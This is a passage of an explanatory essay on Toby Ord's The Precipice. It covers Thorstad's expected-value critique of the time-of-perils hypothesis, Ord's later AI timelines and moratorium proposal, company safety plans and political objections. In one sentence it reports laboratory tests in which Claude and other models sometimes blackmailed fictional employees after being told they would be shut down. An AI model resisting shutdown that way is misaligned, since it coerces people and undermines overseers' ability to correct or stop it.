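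Other assumptions help less than you might expect. If we measure cuts in percentage points, the same cut is worth a hundred times less at a risk of 20% than at 0.2%. Thorstad also lets the value of a century grow with the square of time, as it might if populations and living standards kept rising. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 49,950*v* if the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 4.5*v* if it is 20%. He also supposes that people today could lower the risk in every future century at once. If the risk starts at 20% per century, a 10% cut in every century is worth five-ninths of *v*, and a 90% cut is worth 45*v*.

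### Adding an end to the danger

The time of perils changes the result. Suppose the risk is *r* for *N* dangerous centuries and then drops to a lower level for good. Call the value of a future at that lower level V<sub>SAFE</sub>. Cutting this century's risk by *f* is now worth:

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>] + *r*(1 − *r*)<sup>*N*−1</sup>*f*V<sub>SAFE</sub>

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous period, which can't exceed *fv*. The rest is the gain from reaching safety. The cut raises the chance of surviving this century by *fr*, but humanity must still get through *N* − 1 more dangerous centuries to reach a safe future worth V<sub>SAFE</sub>.

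Take a risk of 20%, a cut of 10%, two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1% per century. V<sub>SAFE</sub> is then 0.999/0.001, or 999*v*, and the cut is worth:

0.1 × (1 − 0.8<sup>2</sup>)*v* + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 999*v* = 0.036*v* + 15.984*v* ≈ 16*v*

The text of Thorstad's preprint gives 160 centuries for this case, but its own formula and table give 16. The larger figure belongs to a later risk of 0.01%. Here is what the same 10% cut is worth on other assumptions:

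| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3.0*v* | 0.1*v* |

Each extra dangerous century cuts the gain from reaching safety by 20%. If there are fifty of them, humanity has only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of reaching safety, so it hardly matters how safe the world is afterwards. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. The one who faces it only this weekend should do almost anything to survive, while the one who faces it for a year would do better to enjoy the time left.

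So the dangerous period has to be short and the risk after it has to be tiny. Ord's few centuries fit the left of the table well enough, but the later risk is harder to make low enough. Ord puts natural risk at about one in 10,000 per century, which is the bottom row. Even if humanity removed every danger of its own making, it would gain only 160*v* from the cut, unless future centuries were worth more than this one or people also learned to prevent natural disasters. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, considers a future of a billion years. To have even one chance in 100 million of lasting that long, humanity would need a constant risk below about two in a million per century. For a 50% chance, the risk would have to be below one in 14 million per century.

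These figures assume that the later risk stays constant, which makes an eventual catastrophe certain. Ord hopes the risk will keep falling. If it shrinks by a tenth each century, as in his example, humanity may never suffer a catastrophe, and V<sub>SAFE</sub> has no upper limit. Ord then doesn't have to predict a sudden drop to one in a million, but he does need the decline to continue forever, and that requires an explanation of what would sustain it.

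### Why would the risk fall?

Ord's reasoning alone seems to imply that the danger will grow, because if it is high now due to powerful technology, more powerful technology should make it higher. Thorstad examines three reasons to expect the danger to fall instead.

One is the growth of wisdom, including the civilisational virtues that Ord hopes humanity will acquire. Thorstad complains that neither Sagan nor Ord explains why such growth should come soon or how it would cut risk so sharply. He uses unity as an example. If a country with 5% of the world's people became part of a united humanity, it would have twenty times as many people to protect, and so at most twenty times as much reason to care. For India and China, which each hold more than 15%, the factor would be less than seven. Even if unity cut the risk by the full factor of twenty, from 20% to 1% per century, it would achieve little,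 as the top row of the table shows. Thorstad finds patience no more promising, since voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are. He admits that several virtues together might do more. Three separate tenfold reductions would make a thousandfold one, but nobody has yet shown that they would happen.

Leopold Aschenbrenner offered a mechanism in 2020. Some economists think that pollution rises as a country gets richer and then falls, because wealthy people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. Aschenbrenner applied this to existential risk. In his model, workers produce either consumption goods, *C*, or safety, *H*. The output of each sector depends on its technology, *A* or *B*, and on its labour, *L*:

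*C* = *A*<sup>α</sup>*L*<sub>C</sub> and *H* = *B*<sup>α</sup>*L*<sub>H</sub>

Consumption raises the risk and safety lowers it:

risk = δ*C*<sup>ε</sup>*H*<sup>−β</sup>

Here α and δ are constants, and ε and β measure how strongly consumption and safety affect the risk. If extra consumption loses its value to people quickly enough, and ε isn't much larger than β, the best policy moves workers and research into safety fast enough to drive the risk towards zero. The risk may climb for centuries first, but humanity then has a real chance of lasting billions of years.

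Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for the time of perils, but he doubts that it fits the dangers Ord fears most. Consumption drives climate change, whereas engineered pandemics and AI become more dangerous as technology advances, and the safety sector uses the same advances. Safety research can also create risks. A system for deflecting asteroids could steer one towards Earth, and Ord himself thinks research on such systems is a bad idea. The argument also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best way. Each country bears only part of the harm from a global catastrophe and would like others to pay for preventing it. Ord complains that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing such catastrophes, which is evidence that societies are nowhere near the best division now. A commenter on an online version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*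 suspected that the result depends mainly on the assumption that safety research cuts risk exponentially and fast. If so, Aschenbrenner has shown what effective safety research would achieve but has given little reason to expect research to be that effective.

The remaining hope is that settling space will end the danger. Sagan thought that a civilisation must do so to survive, and Elon Musk gives the same reason for going to Mars. Settlement would help against asteroids, which are very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But even if it removed all natural risk and all risk from climate change, Ord's estimate of the total risk would fall by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could resist an AI able to take over Earth, or that they would be safe from people able to release a deadly germ here, who might send it there too. Colonies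 light years apart might have years of warning, but humanity won't have such colonies for many millennia. Ord doesn't rely on this argument, so his case is little weaker if it fails.

### The argument in the footnote

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside a fourth reason, that AI itself might end the time of perils. This is a large omission for Ord's case, since AI is the largest risk in his table.

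Part of the argument concerns the kind of risk that AI poses. Nuclear weapons create a state risk, which lasts as long as the arsenals exist. Building an AI more capable than humanity may be a transition risk, which people face during the change and may not face again if they come through it in control. The uncertainty about whether such AI is possible is also settled only once, rather than every century. A model that repeats the same 20% risk in each century therefore makes the long run look worse than it is.

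A successful AI transition alone wouldn't make the future safe. Without AI, the dangers in Ord's table still add up to a risk of 8.7%, mostly from engineered pandemics and dangers nobody has foreseen. If the risk stayed at that level every century, the future after the transition would be worth only about ten centuries.

The hypothesis therefore needs the bolder claim that a well-aligned AI would deal with the other risks too. Thorstad cites Bostrom's version, in which AI puts civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage them all, but leaves it out because it raises conceptual and empirical questions too difficult to settle in a paper. If Bostrom's version is right, it would explain both why the danger would be short and why the later risk would be tiny, without relying on slow moral growth or distant colonies.

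The protection would also have to last, and an entity strong enough to stop every would-be bioterrorist on Earth could impose a permanent dystopia. Humanity's future would depend on getting the entity's goals right and on how it is governed. Still, such protection is a more specific reason to expect a large and lasting fall in risk than any of the three that Thorstad tests, and his objections to those three don't refute it.

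### How much credence is enough?

Thorstad called the hypothesis "probably false" in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) and found the arguments for it inconclusive in *High risk, low reward*. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, replied that neither verdict is enough to rule out high stakes. Expected value is an average over everything that might be true, so even a 1% chance of enormous stakes can dominate the result.

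The formulas support Chappell's point. Suppose you are 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% per century forever, and give a 1% chance that it will fall to one in a million after two dangerous centuries. If the time of perils is real, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 16,000*v*. Averaged over both possibilities, it is still worth about 160*v*. But if you lower your credence from 1% to one in 100,000, the value falls to about a quarter of *v*, so the disagreement is about how improbable the hypothesis is.

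The blogger Bentham's Bulldog went further in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. He argued that if there is a 0.01% chance that the future holds 10<sup>52</sup> happy people, Bostrom's figure, then reducing existential risk easily beats any short-term project, even if Thorstad's objections make it a hundred times less valuable.

Thorstad answered both in December 2025, in *Epistemics (Part 10)*. Anyone can name a scenario with vast stakes, he wrote, such as a "time of carols" in which everyone in the future must listen to endless Christmas carols. He would happily give that a probability below 10<sup>−100</sup>. The version of the time of perils that supports very high values combines several strong claims: that risk is now 10–20% per century, will drop within a few centuries, will drop by four or five orders of magnitude, and will then stay low without exception for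 perhaps a million or a billion years. Thorstad thinks it isn't obvious that the combination deserves a probability near 1%, or even near one in 100,000. He also warned against repeatedly appealing to small chances, whether of a huge population or of a disputed moral theory being true, because each appeal lowers the value of reducing the risk by further orders of magnitude.

Chappell replied in the comments that he had offered the 1% to illustrate a point about how expected value works, and that he found the time of perils far more credible than a future of compulsory carols. He seems right about both. Sagan, Ord and Aschenbrenner have at least proposed ways in which the danger could pass, and AI may provide another, while nothing supports a future of compulsory carols. But this doesn't settle whether the right figure is 1% or much smaller, and Thorstad is right to ask for an argument.

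A 2023 project by the research group Rethink Priorities had already tried to examine the parts of this debate separately. Bernard (2023) went through the premises behind the time of perils in *Charting the precipice*, and *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, a summary of the project, describes all of them as controversial. His colleague Arvo Muñoz Morán found that the value of reducing risk depends heavily on how long the reduction lasts and how fast the value of the future grows. Reducing risk had astronomical value only under cubic or logistic growth, which humanity might achieve by spreading to other planets. Space settlement may therefore matter to this debate more for the value it adds to the future than for the protection it offers.

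### What survives if Thorstad is right

Thorstad assumes the risk is high, so his argument doesn't count against Ord's estimate of one in six. It is also consistent with Ord's claim that such a risk can't last, although the era would then probably end in catastrophe. A good part of the case for acting still holds, because a disaster this century would threaten people who are already alive, the only ones Gowers counted. Thorstad accepts that some efforts may be cheap enough to justify for their sake alone, and that spending more on existential risk could still be quite valuable.

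Ord could no longer claim that this work is vastly more important than fighting poverty or disease. Holt's worry that the living must become slaves to the unborn would also have less force, because on Thorstad's figures we should expect far fewer future people.

Ord's strategy would also need a different emphasis if the next century is just as dangerous as this one. Getting through this century would be worth much less, and the greatest value would lie in lowering the risk permanently, as his idea of existential security requires. In the Simple Model, cutting a 20% risk by 99.99% in every century would be worth about 50,000*v*. Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today could still keep risk low millions of years from now, and he knows of no proposal that would eliminate it permanently.

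## What the book changed in AI strategy, and where Ord stands now (2020 to 2026)

Ord's book was also finding readers in politics. On 22 September 2021 Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, addressed the UN General Assembly. *PM speech at the UN General Assembly* (Johnson, 2021) repeats Ord's comparison of humanity to a sixteen-year-old and quotes him by name: "we are just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble". Johnson didn't mention the book, and he used the comparison to press countries to cut carbon emissions at the Glasgow climate summit. He mentioned AI only once, as a way to produce more food, though Ord thinks AI is a hundred times more likely than climate change to ruin humanity's future.

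Researchers took up Ord's concepts more directly. Thorstad got his Simple Model from Ord, then used it to argue against him, and Sandberg tested whether a civilisation could have the virtues Ord wants for it. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen used Ord's term "existential risk factor", which means something that raises existential risk without being a catastrophe itself.

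The book also seems to have changed people's careers. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord writes that he often meets people working on the biggest risks who say the book inspired them to do so. He had hesitated to write it because he feared that advanced AI might arrive first, but he now counts it among the best things he has done. His account is credible, but an author is most likely to meet readers like these, and nobody knows how many would have entered the field anyway.

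Two larger events followed the book, but neither has a known link to it. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many other AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. In a talk in February 2024, Ord attributed this shift to American controls on chip exports, the release of ChatGPT and the public warnings by Hinton and Bengio. He mentioned Johnson's speech and the summit together as encouraging signs, but he didn't claim that the book had led to the summit.

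### Safety first, and the price of waiting

For AI, Ord's framing supports reaching existential security first and leaving irreversible choices to the long reflection. If the future is long, the delay uses up little of it. Waiting a century would take one ten-millionth of a billion-year future. Cutting the risk of losing that future by a thousandth of a percentage point would gain a hundred times as much as the delay loses.

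That calculation leaves out what might go wrong during the wait. The dangers other than AI in Ord's table add up to 8.7% per century, or about 0.09% per year. Suppose that a well-aligned AI would remove all of them at once, which is the assumption most favorable to moving quickly. If the chance of losing control of AI is 20% today, a ten-year delay is worth it if it lowers that chance below about 19.3%, which a decade of useful safety work would easily do. A century's delay would be much harder to justify, because it would have to lower the chance below about 12.4%.

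Delay also harms some people alive now, who will die of diseases that a more advanced AI might have helped to cure. Someone who cares only about the living can favour delay only if the danger of dying from badly built AI outweighs that loss.

### What had changed by 2024

In his February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear war had risen, and the changes in pandemic and AI risk were mixed. He gave no new figures because he had usually rounded the old ones to the nearest factor of ten, and no risk had changed enough to alter them.

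Climate risk fell for two reasons. Emissions were heading for the lower half of the range scientists had considered, well below the path behind many of the worst predictions. The UN's climate panel had also narrowed its estimate of how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, from a likely range of 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Most of the existential risk comes from extreme warming, so the narrower range lowers the risk even though it also makes the best outcomes less likely. Ord distinguishes between the two reasons because people's efforts had reduced emissions, whereas the climate had never been as sensitive as the worst estimates allowed.

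On nuclear war, Ord pointed to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and noted that the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals would expire in February 2026. He thought stockpiles, which had fallen since 1986, would probably grow again. Meanwhile, the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear risk, had stopped funding it.

Covid gave Ord reasons for both hope and alarm. Several vaccines were ready within a year; the previous record was ten. But countries united against the disease for only a few months before politics divided them, and Britain and America then spent little preparing for the next pandemic. He was most enthusiastic about clean indoor air and about sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, which could reveal a new germ before anyone knows to look for it. Both work against unknown diseases and are hard to turn into weapons.

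### Language models, racing and governance

Ord described three changes in AI, the first of them technical. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were agents that learned to win games by trial and error, and he based his takeover scenario on a more powerful version of them. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, which learn by predicting human writing. They weren't inherently agents, so the scenario no longer applied directly. They had also absorbed a vast amount of human moral judgment, so the difficulty had shifted from teaching an AI what people value to getting it to care. Ord suggested that their abilities might level off near the human level, because people had written the text they learned from. He also suggested that laboratories might build a very capable AI that wasn't an agent and use it to help make agents safe.

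Much of this reassurance is out of date. Ord expected that people would be able to turn language models into agents, and companies have since done so. They now also train the models by trial and error, as Ord discussed in a later essay, and this brings back part of the method that worried him in 2020. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei reports that AI was already writing much of the code at Anthropic, the AI company he runs. In laboratory tests, Anthropic's model Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees after being told it would be shut down, and models from other companies often did the same. AI has also proved theorems that no mathematician could, so its abilities have not levelled off at the human level.

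Ord's point about values has held up better. Amodei thinks that models pick up many humanlike motives from their training text, so he rejects the argument that they will inevitably seek power to achieve a single goal. On this view, Ord's original agent is a poor model of today's systems, but those systems are still unpredictable enough to be dangerous.

The second change was that the race among laboratories had become one among the world's largest companies. Microsoft had rushed out a chatbot that threatened some of its users, and Google responded by merging its two AI laboratories and putting their models into products. Ord worried that these companies would resist regulation and make it harder for a laboratory to stop when it saw danger, and commercial pressure has only grown since.

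Ord counted better governance, the third change, as good news, but it proved easy to reverse. He was right that politicians could come to take the risk seriously within months, though they could also stop just as quickly. President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety lasted until Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, and a year later Amodei complained that the opportunities of AI, more than its risks, were driving political decisions. By the autumn of 2026 the political mood had shifted again, and the White House had agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

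### Planning for an unknown date

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord estimated when transformative AI might arrive. He means AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years away. He gives it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years.

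These numbers imply a 90% chance of transformative AI within a century. If that replaced the 50% in his 2020 calculation, his one-in-ten estimate of the risk from AI would rise to about 18%. He hasn't published such a revision, though, and may also have changed his mind about the chance of losing control.

Ord's main argument is that nobody should plan around a single date for the arrival of AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. His example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for predicting that such AI will come soon. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would come by then, and a 10% chance that it would take more than about 25 years. A government minister might take such a forecast as permission to pick whichever date is convenient. Ord compares that to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year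 and carries on as if it won't.

He therefore recommends a mix of work. Some people should prepare for AI that arrives soon, when the world will be least ready. Others should found research fields, train students or build institutions that may need a decade to produce results. The chance that AI arrives first reduces the expected value of a five-year project by only about a fifth, and the project's benefits may be several times larger than those of a quick one. Ord thinks governments neglect the possibility that AI arrives soon, while people who already work on AI safety may neglect later dates. He also warns safety workers against tying their plans too closely to today's leading companies and politicians, who may not matter in 2035.

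### What he thought AI couldn't do in July

Ord defended his dates more fully in an interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded on 2 July 2026 and posted in August as 80,000 Hours (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He was impressed that AI had disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. But he said AI hadn't shown it could choose interesting questions or invent new branches of mathematics, as Claude Shannon did with information theory. He had similar doubts about AI's ability to do AI research, which requires deciding which experiments to run and spotting the problems that matter. He thought AI was unlikely to improve itself in an explosive burst, though he took the possibility seriously.

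In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. In November came an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open question in mathematics. People had posed these problems, so the results don't test whether AI can choose good questions, but they make proof look like a much smaller obstacle than it did in July.

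Ord's doubt about experiments has fared worse. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude designed the experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and Claude drew the conclusions. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task. AI has now shown that it can choose experiments well, though eight tasks can't show that it could invent a new approach to the whole field.

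Two people whose forecasts Ord had cited in March drew different lessons. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had given a median of 2032 for AI that learns on the job like a person. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Ege Erdil, Ord's example of someone with late dates, still gave a median of 2040 for full automation in a debate Patel published the same month. The whole range of forecasts has moved earlier but is still wide, so Ord's advice about planning holds up better than his reasons for expecting a long wait.

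### A moratorium on superintelligence

Ord's book rejected a ban on AI, but in the July interview he argued for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thought the United States and China could eventually agree to one. The proposal is narrower than a general ban because it would not restrict ordinary AI, and it is easier to enforce because only a few companies make the equipment needed to produce advanced chips. Ord had discussed the lessons of earlier scientific moratoria in Forethought's *Inference scaling, AI agents and moratoria*.

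Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause because development resumes after a pause unless someone objects, whereas a moratorium lasts until society finds a compelling reason to lift it. He thinks the burden of proof should fall on those who want to lift the ban, because even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths among people alive today. He adds that neither Silicon Valley nor the West has the right to take that risk for everyone, and that building superintelligence would be very hard to justify if less than half of humanity wanted it.

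Countries would need a way to check that their rivals were complying. Ord suggests inspections, chips that report their location, and matched cuts in computing power. He recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union once proved they were scrapping bombers by sawing them in half where spy planes could see them. Such methods take time to devise, so he criticizes people who dismiss verification after less than a day's thought. Hidden training runs are harder to count than bombers on a runway, though, and software can become more efficient without new chips.

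Ord also has more faith in moral norms than most people who write about AI. Scientists could clone people, but few want to, and he hopes AI researchers will come to feel the same way about the most reckless work. Cloning is a weak precedent, because its inventors never had the prospect of making trillions of dollars from it.

He admits that he doesn't yet know where to set the limit. A moratorium might limit how capable AI may become, how fast it may improve each year, or how much computing power companies may use to automate AI research. It could backfire if many companies stopped just below the limit, ready to race once it was lifted. But a ban that lasted might come to seem normal and discourage investors from betting that it would end. The proposal fits the Precipice strategy because it postpones an irreversible step without ruling it out forever. But the plan is unfinished, because nobody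 can enforce a limit that hasn't been defined.

### How the companies would slow down

In January, Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. By November he wanted to slow it down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws that would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and give independent evaluators access like that of employees. The laws would also limit how fast AI may build better AI, by requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps create the next one. He still thinks a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", because it would delay great benefits and give authoritarian states a chance to get ahead.

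On 30 November OpenAI made its own proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, while insisting that companies should keep building smarter AI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that laboratories would agree on the limits and have to show adequate safeguards before each step up. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied within days that companies could easily game that measure and that it misses much of what makes a model capable.

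Both plans resemble Ord's in making progress depend on safety, but they assume that AI will keep advancing. Amodei would slow development, and OpenAI would add checkpoints to it. Ord would halt it below superintelligence and require a reason to go further. The delays differ just as much, because 90 days may be enough to test a model but not for humanity to work out what future it wants. The companies also profit from continuing, so their judgment that stopping is impossible deserves some suspicion, even though the worry about rivals is real.

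The resemblance doesn't show that Ord influenced either plan. Amodei was working on AI risk by 2016, four years before the book came out. His January essay sounds much like the book when it describes humanity as in a turbulent adolescence and about to receive more power than it may be mature enough to use. But he takes the image from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their own technological adolescence, and he returns to Sagan at the end. He never mentions Ord or *The Precipice*. Both men draw on Sagan, which is enough to explain the likeness.

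### Political objections to the framing

Many critics think that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI is already doing. When a 2023 open letter called for a pause in AI development, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that the letter ignored exploited workers, synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more.

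That is good evidence about public opinion, but it doesn't show how ministers spend their limited time or how funders spend their limited money. Some measures serve both causes. Cleaner indoor air would prevent colds as well as pandemics, and outside audits could find discrimination as well as dangerous abilities. Other measures compete, and because Ord's framing will usually favour the larger and less certain danger, critics are right to ask for the reasons each time.

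In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that a small, unrepresentative group had built the study of existential risk around its own vision of a technologically advanced future, with vast numbers of people in space. If an existential catastrophe is the loss of humanity's potential, someone has to say what that potential is. They wanted researchers to separate the study of extinction from that vision of the future and to give the public a say in which risks to take.

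Ord can answer that the long reflection leaves the choice of future to everyone, and his demand for worldwide consent to superintelligence partly meets what Cremer and Kemp ask for. But his definition of existential risk can't stay neutral until that reflection is finished. Suppose humanity banned superintelligence forever and lived peacefully on Earth until the planet became uninhabitable. Some people would call that a success, while others would say humanity had wasted nearly all its potential. Almost nobody wants extinction, so the objection has less force against preventing it than against treating a modest future as a disaster.

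The last charge is that the people who warned about AI helped to start the race to build it. A good deal of evidence supports this. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, helped DeepMind get funding and played a critical part in the decision to found OpenAI. Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Amodei founded Anthropic hoping that a careful company could pull the others towards better practices, and he concedes that leading the field also speeds it up.

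The AI race was under way years before Ord's book appeared, so the book can't have started it. Defenders of the companies add that others would have built the same systems nearly as fast, which may be true, though everyone in a race can say it. But the book's framing does give a company that trusts itself more than its rivals a reason to hurry, if a well-aligned AI could end the time of perils for good. Ord rejects that reasoning for countries, because a rival that thought it was about to lose might strike first. The moratorium he argues for would also take the choice to hurry away from companies, including those that entered the race to make it safer.
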